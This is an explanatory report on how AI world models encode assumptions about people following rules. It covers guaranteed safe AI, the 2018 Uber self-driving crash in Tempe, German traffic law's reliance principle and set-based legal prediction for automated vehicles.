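# Designing AI world models around how people actually behave

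## What a world model is and how assumptions about people enter it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a description of how a system's surroundings will respond to the system's actions. Engineers write some world models by hand and learn others from data. They use them to plan a system's actions, to train it, to test it and, in a few cases, to prove that it is safe. The surroundings usually include people. A self-driving car shares the road with pedestrians and other drivers, and a chatbot interacts almost entirely with users. The human model is the part of a world model that covers what people may do, or how likely they are to do it.

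Human models often contain a compliance assumption, which is that people will follow a law, an instruction or a contract term. For example, a model may assume that pedestrians will cross at the crosswalk, that drivers will watch the road while the car steers because the manual tells them to, or that users will keep to the terms of use. People regularly do otherwise, and a system that is safe only when people comply can injure those who don't. Manufacturers of cars and machinery faced this problem long before AI developers did, and product liability law came to hold them responsible for some misuse of their products. AI developers now have to decide how much noncompliance to include in their world models.

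### Three forms of world model

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality and try out actions in it before acting. The term is now used so broadly that the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The team's own definition covers only the physical world. A broader notion is more useful for questions of safety around people, and it covers three different things.

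One kind of world model is an explicit mathematical model, in which engineers write down the possible states of the surroundings and how each state can lead to the next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, along with epidemic simulators, as cases where this has been done by hand. In such a model, an assumption that people will follow the rules is a line that a reader can find and dispute, such as "pedestrians enter the road only at marked crossings."

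A learned simulator does the same work without written rules. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a simulator builds an internal state from past observations and actions. Given that state and a candidate action, it produces a probability distribution over what comes next, including the next observation and any safety cost. A planner can query the simulator while the system is running, and developers can use it to train a system on simulated futures or to grade a finished one. A system trained on simulated futures may keep the simulator's biases long after it has stopped using the simulator. For chatbots, the equivalent is a user simulator, a program (now usually a language model) that plays the user during training or testing.

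Wang and colleagues distinguish simulators built from physics, which may come with explicit conditions under which they are valid, from learned ones, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise. A learned simulator can therefore contain assumptions about people that no engineer chose. If few people jaywalk in the recordings, few will jaywalk in the simulation. Zou (2026) similarly argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that current systems predict well but often leave operational assumptions and the limits of admissible behaviour outside the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that every system trained in a flawed simulator, and every certificate based on it, inherits the flaw. They also found no existing benchmark adequate for judging a world model meant for safety-critical use.

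The remaining form has no separate model, so the assumptions about people lie in the choice of training data and tests. A test suite in which every pedestrian waits for the signal contains the assumption that people obey signals, just as an equation could, but the assumption is harder to spot. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. An engineer might conclude that it fails less than once per million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers grow more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. The test record would not show this change.

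These forms can be combined. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a program can check. This would recover some of the transparency of a hand-written model, but it is still a research programme, not a method ready for use around the public.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

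The most developed account of what a world model must do in a safety argument comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the standard procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property the system should have. It checks whether the system has the property in that environment. If not, it typically produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails.

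Dalrymple and colleagues extended this procedure into a general approach that they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a precise statement of what the system must never do or must always ensure.
- The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, in the form of a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

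A verifier needs a world model to rule out harm, because harm depends on what the system's outputs cause in the world. Without one, a verifier can establish that a car's software never commands more than a certain steering angle, but not that the car never hits anyone, since that depends on where people are and what they do next. Any guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the framework's definition requires the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little.

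World models differ in how much safety they would provide if someone built them successfully, and Dalrymple and colleagues arrange them in six levels:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which set out what brings about what and with what probability. Developers test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models that people have written, such as those in the scientific literature.
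- Level 3: one or more causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that carry a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: again no world model, but for the opposite reason. The specification must hold in every possible world, so there is nothing left to assume.

A single system can use different levels for different parts. Its designers might treat the sensors at Level 5 and the system's interactions with society at a much lower level, because Level 5 rigour is unattainable for social phenomena.

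One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They are right that a written assumption about compliance is easier to challenge than one hidden in a test suite, but it can still be false.

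The approach still has institutional support, though its main public funder has changed direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists world models with formal guarantees among the ways to build systems that meet their specifications. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme on the idea since 2024. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models improved faster than the programme's designers had expected, so the agency dropped a plan to fund specialised ones and put more into mathematical tools. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan, reports that the first applications by May 2026 were in cybersecurity. Robots working around people appear only in its longer list of possible applications, so the human model is the part of the framework with the least practical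 work behind it.

### Modelling people as a set of possible behaviours

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses human behaviour only in a short passage, but much else depends on it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and they note that a model that accurate would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. Instead of predicting what people will do, they suggest using a nondeterministic model, which in the theory of computation means one that lists what may happen without attaching probabilities. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to show that the system meets its specification for all of those behaviours.

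Take a car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb. A predictive model might put the chance that she steps out at 2 percent. A nondeterministic model has two entries, "waits" and "steps out," and the car passes only if it is safe in both cases. In symbols, let B be the set of behaviours and e the highest acceptable probability of harm. The verifier must then show that

P(harm | b) ≤ e for every b in B.

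Individual behaviours may still involve chance. In the framework's formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what follows. This lets it represent both ordinary uncertainty, where we can assign a probability, and what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where no one has a sound basis for assigning one. Uncertainty about which of several things a stranger will do is often Knightian.

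The method doesn't require knowing how likely each behaviour is, but someone must still decide which behaviours belong in the set B, and the guarantee covers only those. If B contains only pedestrians who wait for the signal, even a flawless proof doesn't apply to a pedestrian who doesn't wait. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had this kind of gap, because its software made no allowance for jaywalking.

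Adding behaviours to B can only make the proof harder, because each one is another case in which the system can fail. Seshia and colleagues warned that in city traffic, an environment model that includes too much would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would become useless in practice. They proposed finding the assumptions about the environment that suffice for safety and having the system monitor whether they hold as it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues add a backup controller, verified under weaker assumptions, that takes over when monitoring shows the model to be wrong. This helps with slow changes, such as worsening weather. It helps less with a pedestrian, whose first sign of non-compliance may be a step into the lane, which leaves the backup a second or two to act.

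Security engineers already treat the contents of the set as a decision to make and defend. Dalrymple and colleagues' world model for verifying code that an AI system has translated from one programming language to another includes a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. A threat model that assumed attackers would obey the terms of use would be worthless. Outside security, the practice is less settled. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* asks whoever deploys a system to validate its simulated environment for the intended use and to ensure safe behaviour in conditions that the simulation left out. In product law, intended use is the use that the maker designed the product for and describes in its instructions, and much of the conduct that causes trouble falls outside it.

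### What a compliance assumption does to a guarantee

A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on the contents of the set. Suppose a developer has proved that harm has probability at most e on any trip where the people nearby comply with the rules. Suppose also that on a fraction d of trips somebody fails to comply, and let h be the probability of harm on those trips. Then

P(harm) ≤ (1 − d) × e + d × h.

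The proof does not cover trips with non-compliance, so it places no limit on h. The only safe value to use is the worst one, h = 1. Since (1 − d) × e is no greater than e, this gives

P(harm) ≤ e + d.

If e is 1 in a million and d is 1 in 1,000, the bound is 1,001 in a million, or about 1 in 1,000. The guarantee for actual traffic is therefore about a thousand times weaker than the one the developer proved for compliant traffic. More work on the compliant case would barely change the bound, because even with e at zero it would be 1,000 in a million.

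The expected rate of harm is lower than this upper bound, because most people who cross against the signal reach the other side safely. If 1 breach in 100 led to harm, the true rate would be at most about 11 in a million, and if 1 in 10,000 did, at most about 1.1 in a million. The proof doesn't support either figure, so someone has to find a value for h by measuring it or by extending the proof. If the developer adds the forbidden behaviour to B and shows that harm follows at most once in 1,000 such trips, the overall bound falls to about 2 in a million. This nearly restores the original guarantee, even though the system can be less safe around rule-breakers than around everyone else.

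d also needs care because it counts trips, and each trip contains many encounters. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a closely related case. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Similarly, if a drive has 100 independent encounters and the other person in each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rules, the chance that everyone complies is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Almost one trip in ten then falls outside the proof, even though each person follows the rules 99.9 percent of the time.

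### Negligence, design defect and foreseeability

Courts have long had to decide how much misbehaviour a manufacturer should have planned for, and three of their concepts recur throughout the debate over models of human behaviour.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. An injured person who sues for it ordinarily has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Negligence depends on conduct, so a car maker that skipped a brake test any sensible engineer would have run may be negligent, but one that took every reasonable precaution is not, even if somebody was hurt. The injured person can also be negligent, for example by stepping into traffic without looking.

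A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, shared by every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. For example, a car model has a design defect if its fuel tank sits where an ordinary rear collision will rupture it, even if the factory builds every car correctly. A cracked axle in one car, by contrast, is a manufacturing defect if the car left the factory that way. In design defect cases, courts examine the product more than the maker's conduct, often weighing the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. If a court treats software as a product, a model of human behavior that omits jaywalkers could be a design defect, because every car running that software has the same omission.

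Foreseeability is the legal test of whether a reasonable person in the maker's position would have anticipated a kind of behaviour or harm. The maker need not have predicted the details, such as a particular pedestrian on a particular night. Behaviour can also be foreseeable when the maker does not permit it. A chair maker, for example, can foresee that people will stand on chairs meant for sitting. Lawyers and engineers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Foreseeability matters in negligence, because reasonable people guard against harms they can foresee, and in many design cases. It also offers one rule for deciding what goes into B, a question that nondeterminism leaves open.

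There are four main views of which human actions the set should contain. The first is that it should contain only what the rules permit, and that responsibility for anything else lies with the person who broke them. The second, the foreseeability view, is that it should also include any misuse a reasonable developer would anticipate. The third is that the human model should be fitted to observations of what people do and how often. The fourth and most demanding is that the set should include anything physically possible, which appeals to critics who doubt that anyone can put bounds on human psychology.

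## The 2018 Uber crash, where the software did not expect jaywalkers

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

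*The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. That is broadly accurate, but this gap in the software's model of human behavior was only one of several failures, and fixing it might not have saved Herzberg.

### How the software predicted paths

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if it could not identify the object, "other." To predict where the object would go, the software combined its tracking history, meaning where the sensors had already detected it, with a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane.

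Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict from their observed speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it consistently classified them as pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." This was a partial compliance assumption, because the software could still follow a jaywalker it consistently recognised. The goals for vehicles and bicycles were based on a similar assumption, that anything in a lane will travel along it.

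### The last six seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead of the car. She was walking from the median on the car's left towards its lane. The NTSB's timeline shows how the software labelled her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
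| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

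For about four seconds the sensors tracked a pedestrian moving steadily across the road, but in that time the software never predicted that she would reach the car's lane. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier movement, which would have shown where she was heading. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed a goal based on that label, which was to travel along the lane instead of across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for that to work.

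### Suppressed braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had added a feature called action suppression. For one second the car held back its braking while the system rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The car did not sound an alert when that second began.

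If the danger remained afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, full braking when the car recognised the emergency might just have stopped it in time. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet, and the recorded speeds put it about 73 feet from the point of impact. Real brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, but even so the impact would have been much slower. Removing the one-second delay alone would not have been enough, because braking could build up only at a limited rate. Going from no braking to 0.71 g at that rate takes 1.4 seconds, and the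 car had only 1.2 seconds left.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. In a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, though, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

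### The operator as a safeguard

Uber relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies that its software could not handle, Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings. Operators were instructed to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and never use a phone while driving. Uber was therefore assuming that operators would follow the rules, as well as pedestrians. It could tolerate software that missed some jaywalkers only if the operator would catch the mistakes.

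The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. In the final three minutes before impact she looked down 23 times, the last time from about 6 seconds before impact until 1 second before.

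The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her. Her lawyers claimed that the show was only playing and that she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app, Fox News reported. By either account, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

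Psychologists had known for decades that people are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails. Uber also had evidence from its own staff, having caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Cameras pointed at the operators in every car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* notes that Uber could not document when it had carried out phone checks.

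In the autumn of 2017 Uber also went from two people per car to one. The second person had recorded events on a laptop, and a new tablet made that simple enough for the driver to do. The change let Uber run more cars, but it removed a colleague who could help watch the road and might have objected to the driver's phone use.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures to address their complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak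 oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

Herzberg's own conduct was also a factor. She broke Arizona law by crossing where she did without yielding to traffic, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly suggests she was impaired. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away, but the median also had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway, including one who is crossing illegally.

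The NTSB considered jaywalking a risk that Uber should have anticipated when testing in a city. In Uber's favour, the stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. But the evidence for the NTSB's view is much stronger. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber even trained operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software did not account for them.

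Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He said that over 70 percent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### What a better model of jaywalking would have changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed that December, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with changes to each part of the system that had failed:

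- **Human model:** the software could now give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- **Tracking:** an object kept its history when its label changed.
- **Braking:** Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. Volvo's own safety systems stayed on.
- **Supervision:** each car carried two people again, and a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

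Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. Uber reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking early enough to avoid her. The simulation included all the software changes at once, along with other updates, so it can't show which of them mattered most, though the details of the old design partly answer that question.

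Adding a jaywalking goal alone would probably not have helped Herzberg, because the goal applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, and the old software never classified her as one. The NTSB wrote in its analysis that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them a jaywalking goal. IEEE Spectrum reported instead that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, in which case the assumption about jaywalking would also explain the wrong labels. The rule for predicting a crossing from a person's speed and direction supports the NTSB's account, since it makes sense only if the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks. Some doubt remains, because elsewhere the NTSB links the missing label to the missing crosswalk.

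Keeping her tracking history would probably have helped more. She was walking steadily across the road, so a straight line through her past positions led into the car's lane however the software classified her. Even this might have failed if the software had given more weight to the assumed goal of following a lane than to her actual movement. To cover her case fully, its model of human behavior would have had to allow for crossing under every label, because people push bicycles across roads, cyclists cut across lanes, and an unidentified object may be a person.

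A correct prediction early enough would have made the braking flaws irrelevant that night. The car was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 0.28 g, well within Uber's limits. The flaws would still have endangered anyone who stepped out suddenly from behind a parked van, because the car would have had little time to react however good its predictions were. A better model of pedestrians also would not have fixed the operator's inattention, which left the car without a working backup for any other software mistake.

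### The legal outcome

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement spared the company a possible court precedent on liability for autonomous cars. According to ABC15's *Self-driving Uber couldn't anticipate jaywalker in deadly Tempe crash, NTSB report says*, the family also filed a $10 million notice of claim with the city of Tempe.

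The criminal case went to a neighbouring county's prosecutor because the local office had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation." The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the Yavapai office gave no reasons.

The case against Vasquez went back to the local prosecutor, who charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and, according to The Independent, was sentenced to three years' supervised probation. KTNV reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The settlement and the prosecutor's decision left open whether software that makes no allowance for jaywalkers has a design defect.

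## The view that designers may assume people follow the rules

If designers may assume that people follow the rules, software that doesn't account for jaywalkers isn't necessarily defective. Tesla has made a similar argument about inattentive drivers, and OpenAI has made one about users who break its terms of use. The view is most persuasive in road traffic, where the rules are public and detailed, and where researchers in Munich have used them as premises in mathematical proofs.

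### The reliance principle in German law

Under the reliance principle (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*) of German traffic law, a road user who obeys the rules may normally trust others to obey them too. For example, a driver on a priority road does not have to slow down at every side street in case a waiting car pulls out. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes traffic rules as the basis for this mutual trust.

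German drivers may not always assume that others will follow the rules. Around children, frail people and the elderly, they must slow down and be ready to brake, so as to rule out any danger to them. They must also react when they can see that someone is breaking a rule or is about to. Drivers who are breaking the rules themselves generally lose the right to assume that others will comply, and courts have also denied that right for violations so common that a careful driver would expect them.

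The principle therefore allows designers to assume that people follow the rules unless evidence shows otherwise. It would have given Uber little help, because Herzberg was visibly crossing and jaywalkers were a familiar sight on the route.

### How legal-behaviour prediction works

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has built a similar default into software. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the goal legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as the people around it follow the traffic rules. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes the prediction method.

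The software first computes each road user's reachable set, all the places they could get to within a given time. If someone at position x is moving at velocity v and can accelerate by at most a in any direction, then after t seconds they must be in a circle centred on x + vt with a radius of ½at². Koschi and Althoff assume a maximum of 8 metres per second squared for cars, so a car's circle has a radius of 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two.

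Next, the software deletes whatever would break a traffic rule, such as driving in an oncoming lane or entering a junction when someone else has priority. Most of the rules come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. This leaves

O(t) = O_physical(t) ∩ O_legal(t),

the places that the road user could both physically and legally occupy at time t. The software then looks for a path on which the automated car never overlaps with O(t) for anyone nearby.

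Because the prediction extends only a few seconds ahead, the path must also end in a state that will remain safe, such as a standstill. If the software cannot verify a new manoeuvre with a safe ending, the car carries out the ending verified earlier. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) tested this approach in more than a hundred runs with a BMW and in simulations based on recorded traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its main planner was set to ignore other road users. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of backup to let a more optimistic planner take small risks.

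The software also adds a phantom road user wherever someone relevant could emerge from outside the car's field of view, and predicts its movements like those of a real one. It assumes that phantoms obey the rules too, so a phantom car may come round a blind corner quickly but will not run a red light.

Engineers do not need to formalise every traffic rule for the proof to work. If they leave one out, the software deletes less from the predicted set, so the set is larger than necessary and the car is more cautious.

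### What happens when someone breaks a rule

Koschi and Althoff's defaults already include some misbehaviour, since they allow for drivers exceeding the speed limit by 20 percent. When the software detects a larger violation, it changes its assumptions about that road user only.

| Assumption | Default | After a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 1.2 times the limit | Maximum rises to slightly above the observed speed |
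| Reversing | Vehicles do not reverse | Dropped |
| Right of way | Road users give way when required | Dropped |
| Lanes | Vehicles use lanes going their way | Extended to oncoming lanes, then dropped |

Once a vehicle has left the lanes altogether, the software predicts its movements from physical limits alone. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the web page for the group's prediction tool, notes that each dropped assumption enlarges the area that the other road user might occupy and shrinks the area where the automated car can drive.

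Koschi, Pek and colleagues developed a more detailed version for pedestrians in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*. By default, the software assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement and on crossings where they have priority. It also assumes that they can slow down at 0.6 metres per second squared, so someone walking at 1.4 metres per second needs about 1.6 metres to stop. If a pedestrian heading for the kerb is closer to it than their stopping distance, the prediction already includes part of the road. If they go further into the road than that distance, the prediction adds a two-metre-wide corridor straight across.

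The researchers base this on the Vienna Convention, which they read as requiring precautions even for pedestrians who break the rules. They also suggest that software could stop assuming compliance in advance for a child playing at the roadside. This resembles the German exception for children, but the software would have to recognise the child and the situation.

Unlike Uber's software, such a system should have widened its prediction once Herzberg was walking across the lanes.

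### What the proof covers and leaves out

The proof covers all lawful behaviour that the model can represent, including unlikely behaviour such as the car ahead suddenly braking as hard as it can, but not the start of a violation. For example, a pedestrian may be standing at the kerb as a car approaches at 50 km/h. The model assumes she will stay there, because she easily can. If she steps out, the software can revise its prediction within a fraction of a second, but the car still needs about 12 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared. If she is closer than that and the car cannot steer around her, the revision comes too late. Koschi and Althoff propose switching to a mode that tries to reduce the harm once a collision is inevitable.

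The method therefore makes harm very unlikely when everyone complies (e in the earlier formula) but puts no bound on harm when someone doesn't (h). Reacting to visible violations should still lower h in practice.

Some of the "physical" limits are also assumptions about behaviour. By default, Koschi and Althoff limit pedestrians to a speed of 2 metres per second and an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, which assumes they are walking. A child who starts running can therefore leave the predicted area before the software measures the higher speed, even if the child breaks no rule.

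Koschi and Althoff tested the prediction software on public roads near Munich in March 2019, on four drives along a 17-kilometre route. The software had to raise the acceleration limit for 6.9 percent of the pedestrians it detected and the speed limit for 5.8 percent. Only 0.2 percent of motor vehicles exceeded the 20 percent speeding margin, but 31 percent of cyclists left the lanes marked for them on the map. The researchers attribute most of the violations to measurement error and gaps in the map.

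The drives provide little evidence about more dangerous violations. The software had no information about right of way, so it could not detect when someone failed to yield. The researchers also lacked approval to let the car follow its planned paths, and calculated those paths afterwards.

### SanDRA, a recent example

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies the method to a car that uses a large language model to make driving decisions. Its system, SanDRA, describes the traffic scene in words and asks the model for a ranked list of actions, such as slowing down and staying in lane. It translates each action into formal logic and checks whether the car can carry it out without entering space that others might occupy. The car takes the first action that passes, or follows a fail-safe plan if none does.

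In one example, the user told the car to drive faster as it approached a junction with traffic lights. The language model, GPT-4o, first proposed accelerating into the right-hand lane. SanDRA rejected this because the vehicle ahead would have left the car no safe position after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the second proposal, to change lanes at the same speed, and accepted the third, to slow down and stay in lane.

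Lin and colleagues then ran SanDRA 30 times in each of three simulated motorway settings. It had no collisions when it considered the full set of movements predicted for other vehicles, but avoided collisions in 73 to 83 percent of runs when it considered only each vehicle's most likely path. DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, avoided them in 53 to 93 percent. The SanDRA runs did not include a further check that the car itself obeys traffic rules.

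The results are good evidence for planning around a set of behaviours instead of one best guess. They test the compliance assumption only weakly, because the other vehicles followed a standard car-following model designed to avoid collisions. Lin and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only for behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules and the other modelling assumptions. Real drivers often break such rules. In a separate test on recorded city traffic, the researchers left out the rules for the car itself because many of the recorded drivers had broken them.

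### Tractable proofs and moving traffic

Koschi and Althoff argue that absolute safety is impossible because anyone can drive into the back of an automated car. They say most probabilistic methods provide no guarantee of safety, and they prefer one based on stated legal assumptions. If every road user met the standard of legal safety, there would be no collisions. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a related scheme, also considers who would be to blame for a crash.

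Assuming that people follow the rules also keeps traffic moving. Suppose two cars pass each other at 50 km/h on a two-lane road, with 1.5 metres between them. With a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the oncoming car could swerve across that gap in about 0.6 seconds, while the cars got 17 metres closer. If a car had to be safe against such a swerve, it could never pass oncoming traffic. Stopping would not help, because the other car could still hit it.

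Engineers call the resulting paralysis the freezing robot problem. *Don't double it* (2026) notes that worst-case assumptions about hidden road users can cause deadlock in dense traffic, and can create danger by making the automated car unpredictable. Koschi and Althoff saw a small example on their test drives. Without right-of-way information, the software had to allow for an oncoming vehicle crossing the car's lane, and it could not find a safe path. Pek found that, with the legal assumptions in place, the method did not make cars overly cautious in recorded traffic.

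This is a convincing reason to leave some unlawful behaviour out of the model, but not all of it. A car could not drive at all if it had to allow for every oncoming vehicle swerving into it, but it may only need to slow down to allow for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

### Fairness and the weight given to rule-breakers

Slowing down is still a burden, and much of it falls on people who have done nothing wrong, such as passengers and the drivers behind. One response is to change people's behaviour instead of the model. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a book on automated driving, points out that human drivers speed, follow too closely and fail to yield to pedestrians. It argues that authorities should enforce the rules against these drivers instead of extending today's lax enforcement to automated vehicles. Stricter enforcement would make it more accurate to assume that people follow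 the rules, but only after it had changed how they drive.

Fairness is harder to settle when avoiding a rule-breaker would endanger someone else. Geisslinger and colleagues keep rule-breakers in their model but give less weight to the risk they bear. For each path the car could take, their planner estimates every road user's risk R, the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. It then combines three costs: one for overall risk, one for unequal risk and one for the worst possible harm. If a person is responsible for the danger, the planner reduces their share of the first cost, in effect replacing R with

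(1 − r)R, where 0 ≤ r < 1.

The planner assigns responsibility using legal reachable sets like those of Althoff's group. A person counts as responsible if a possible collision lies outside the area they could lawfully reach. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small r however they behave, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. r must stay below 1, because at 1 the car would ignore that person's risk in the first cost.

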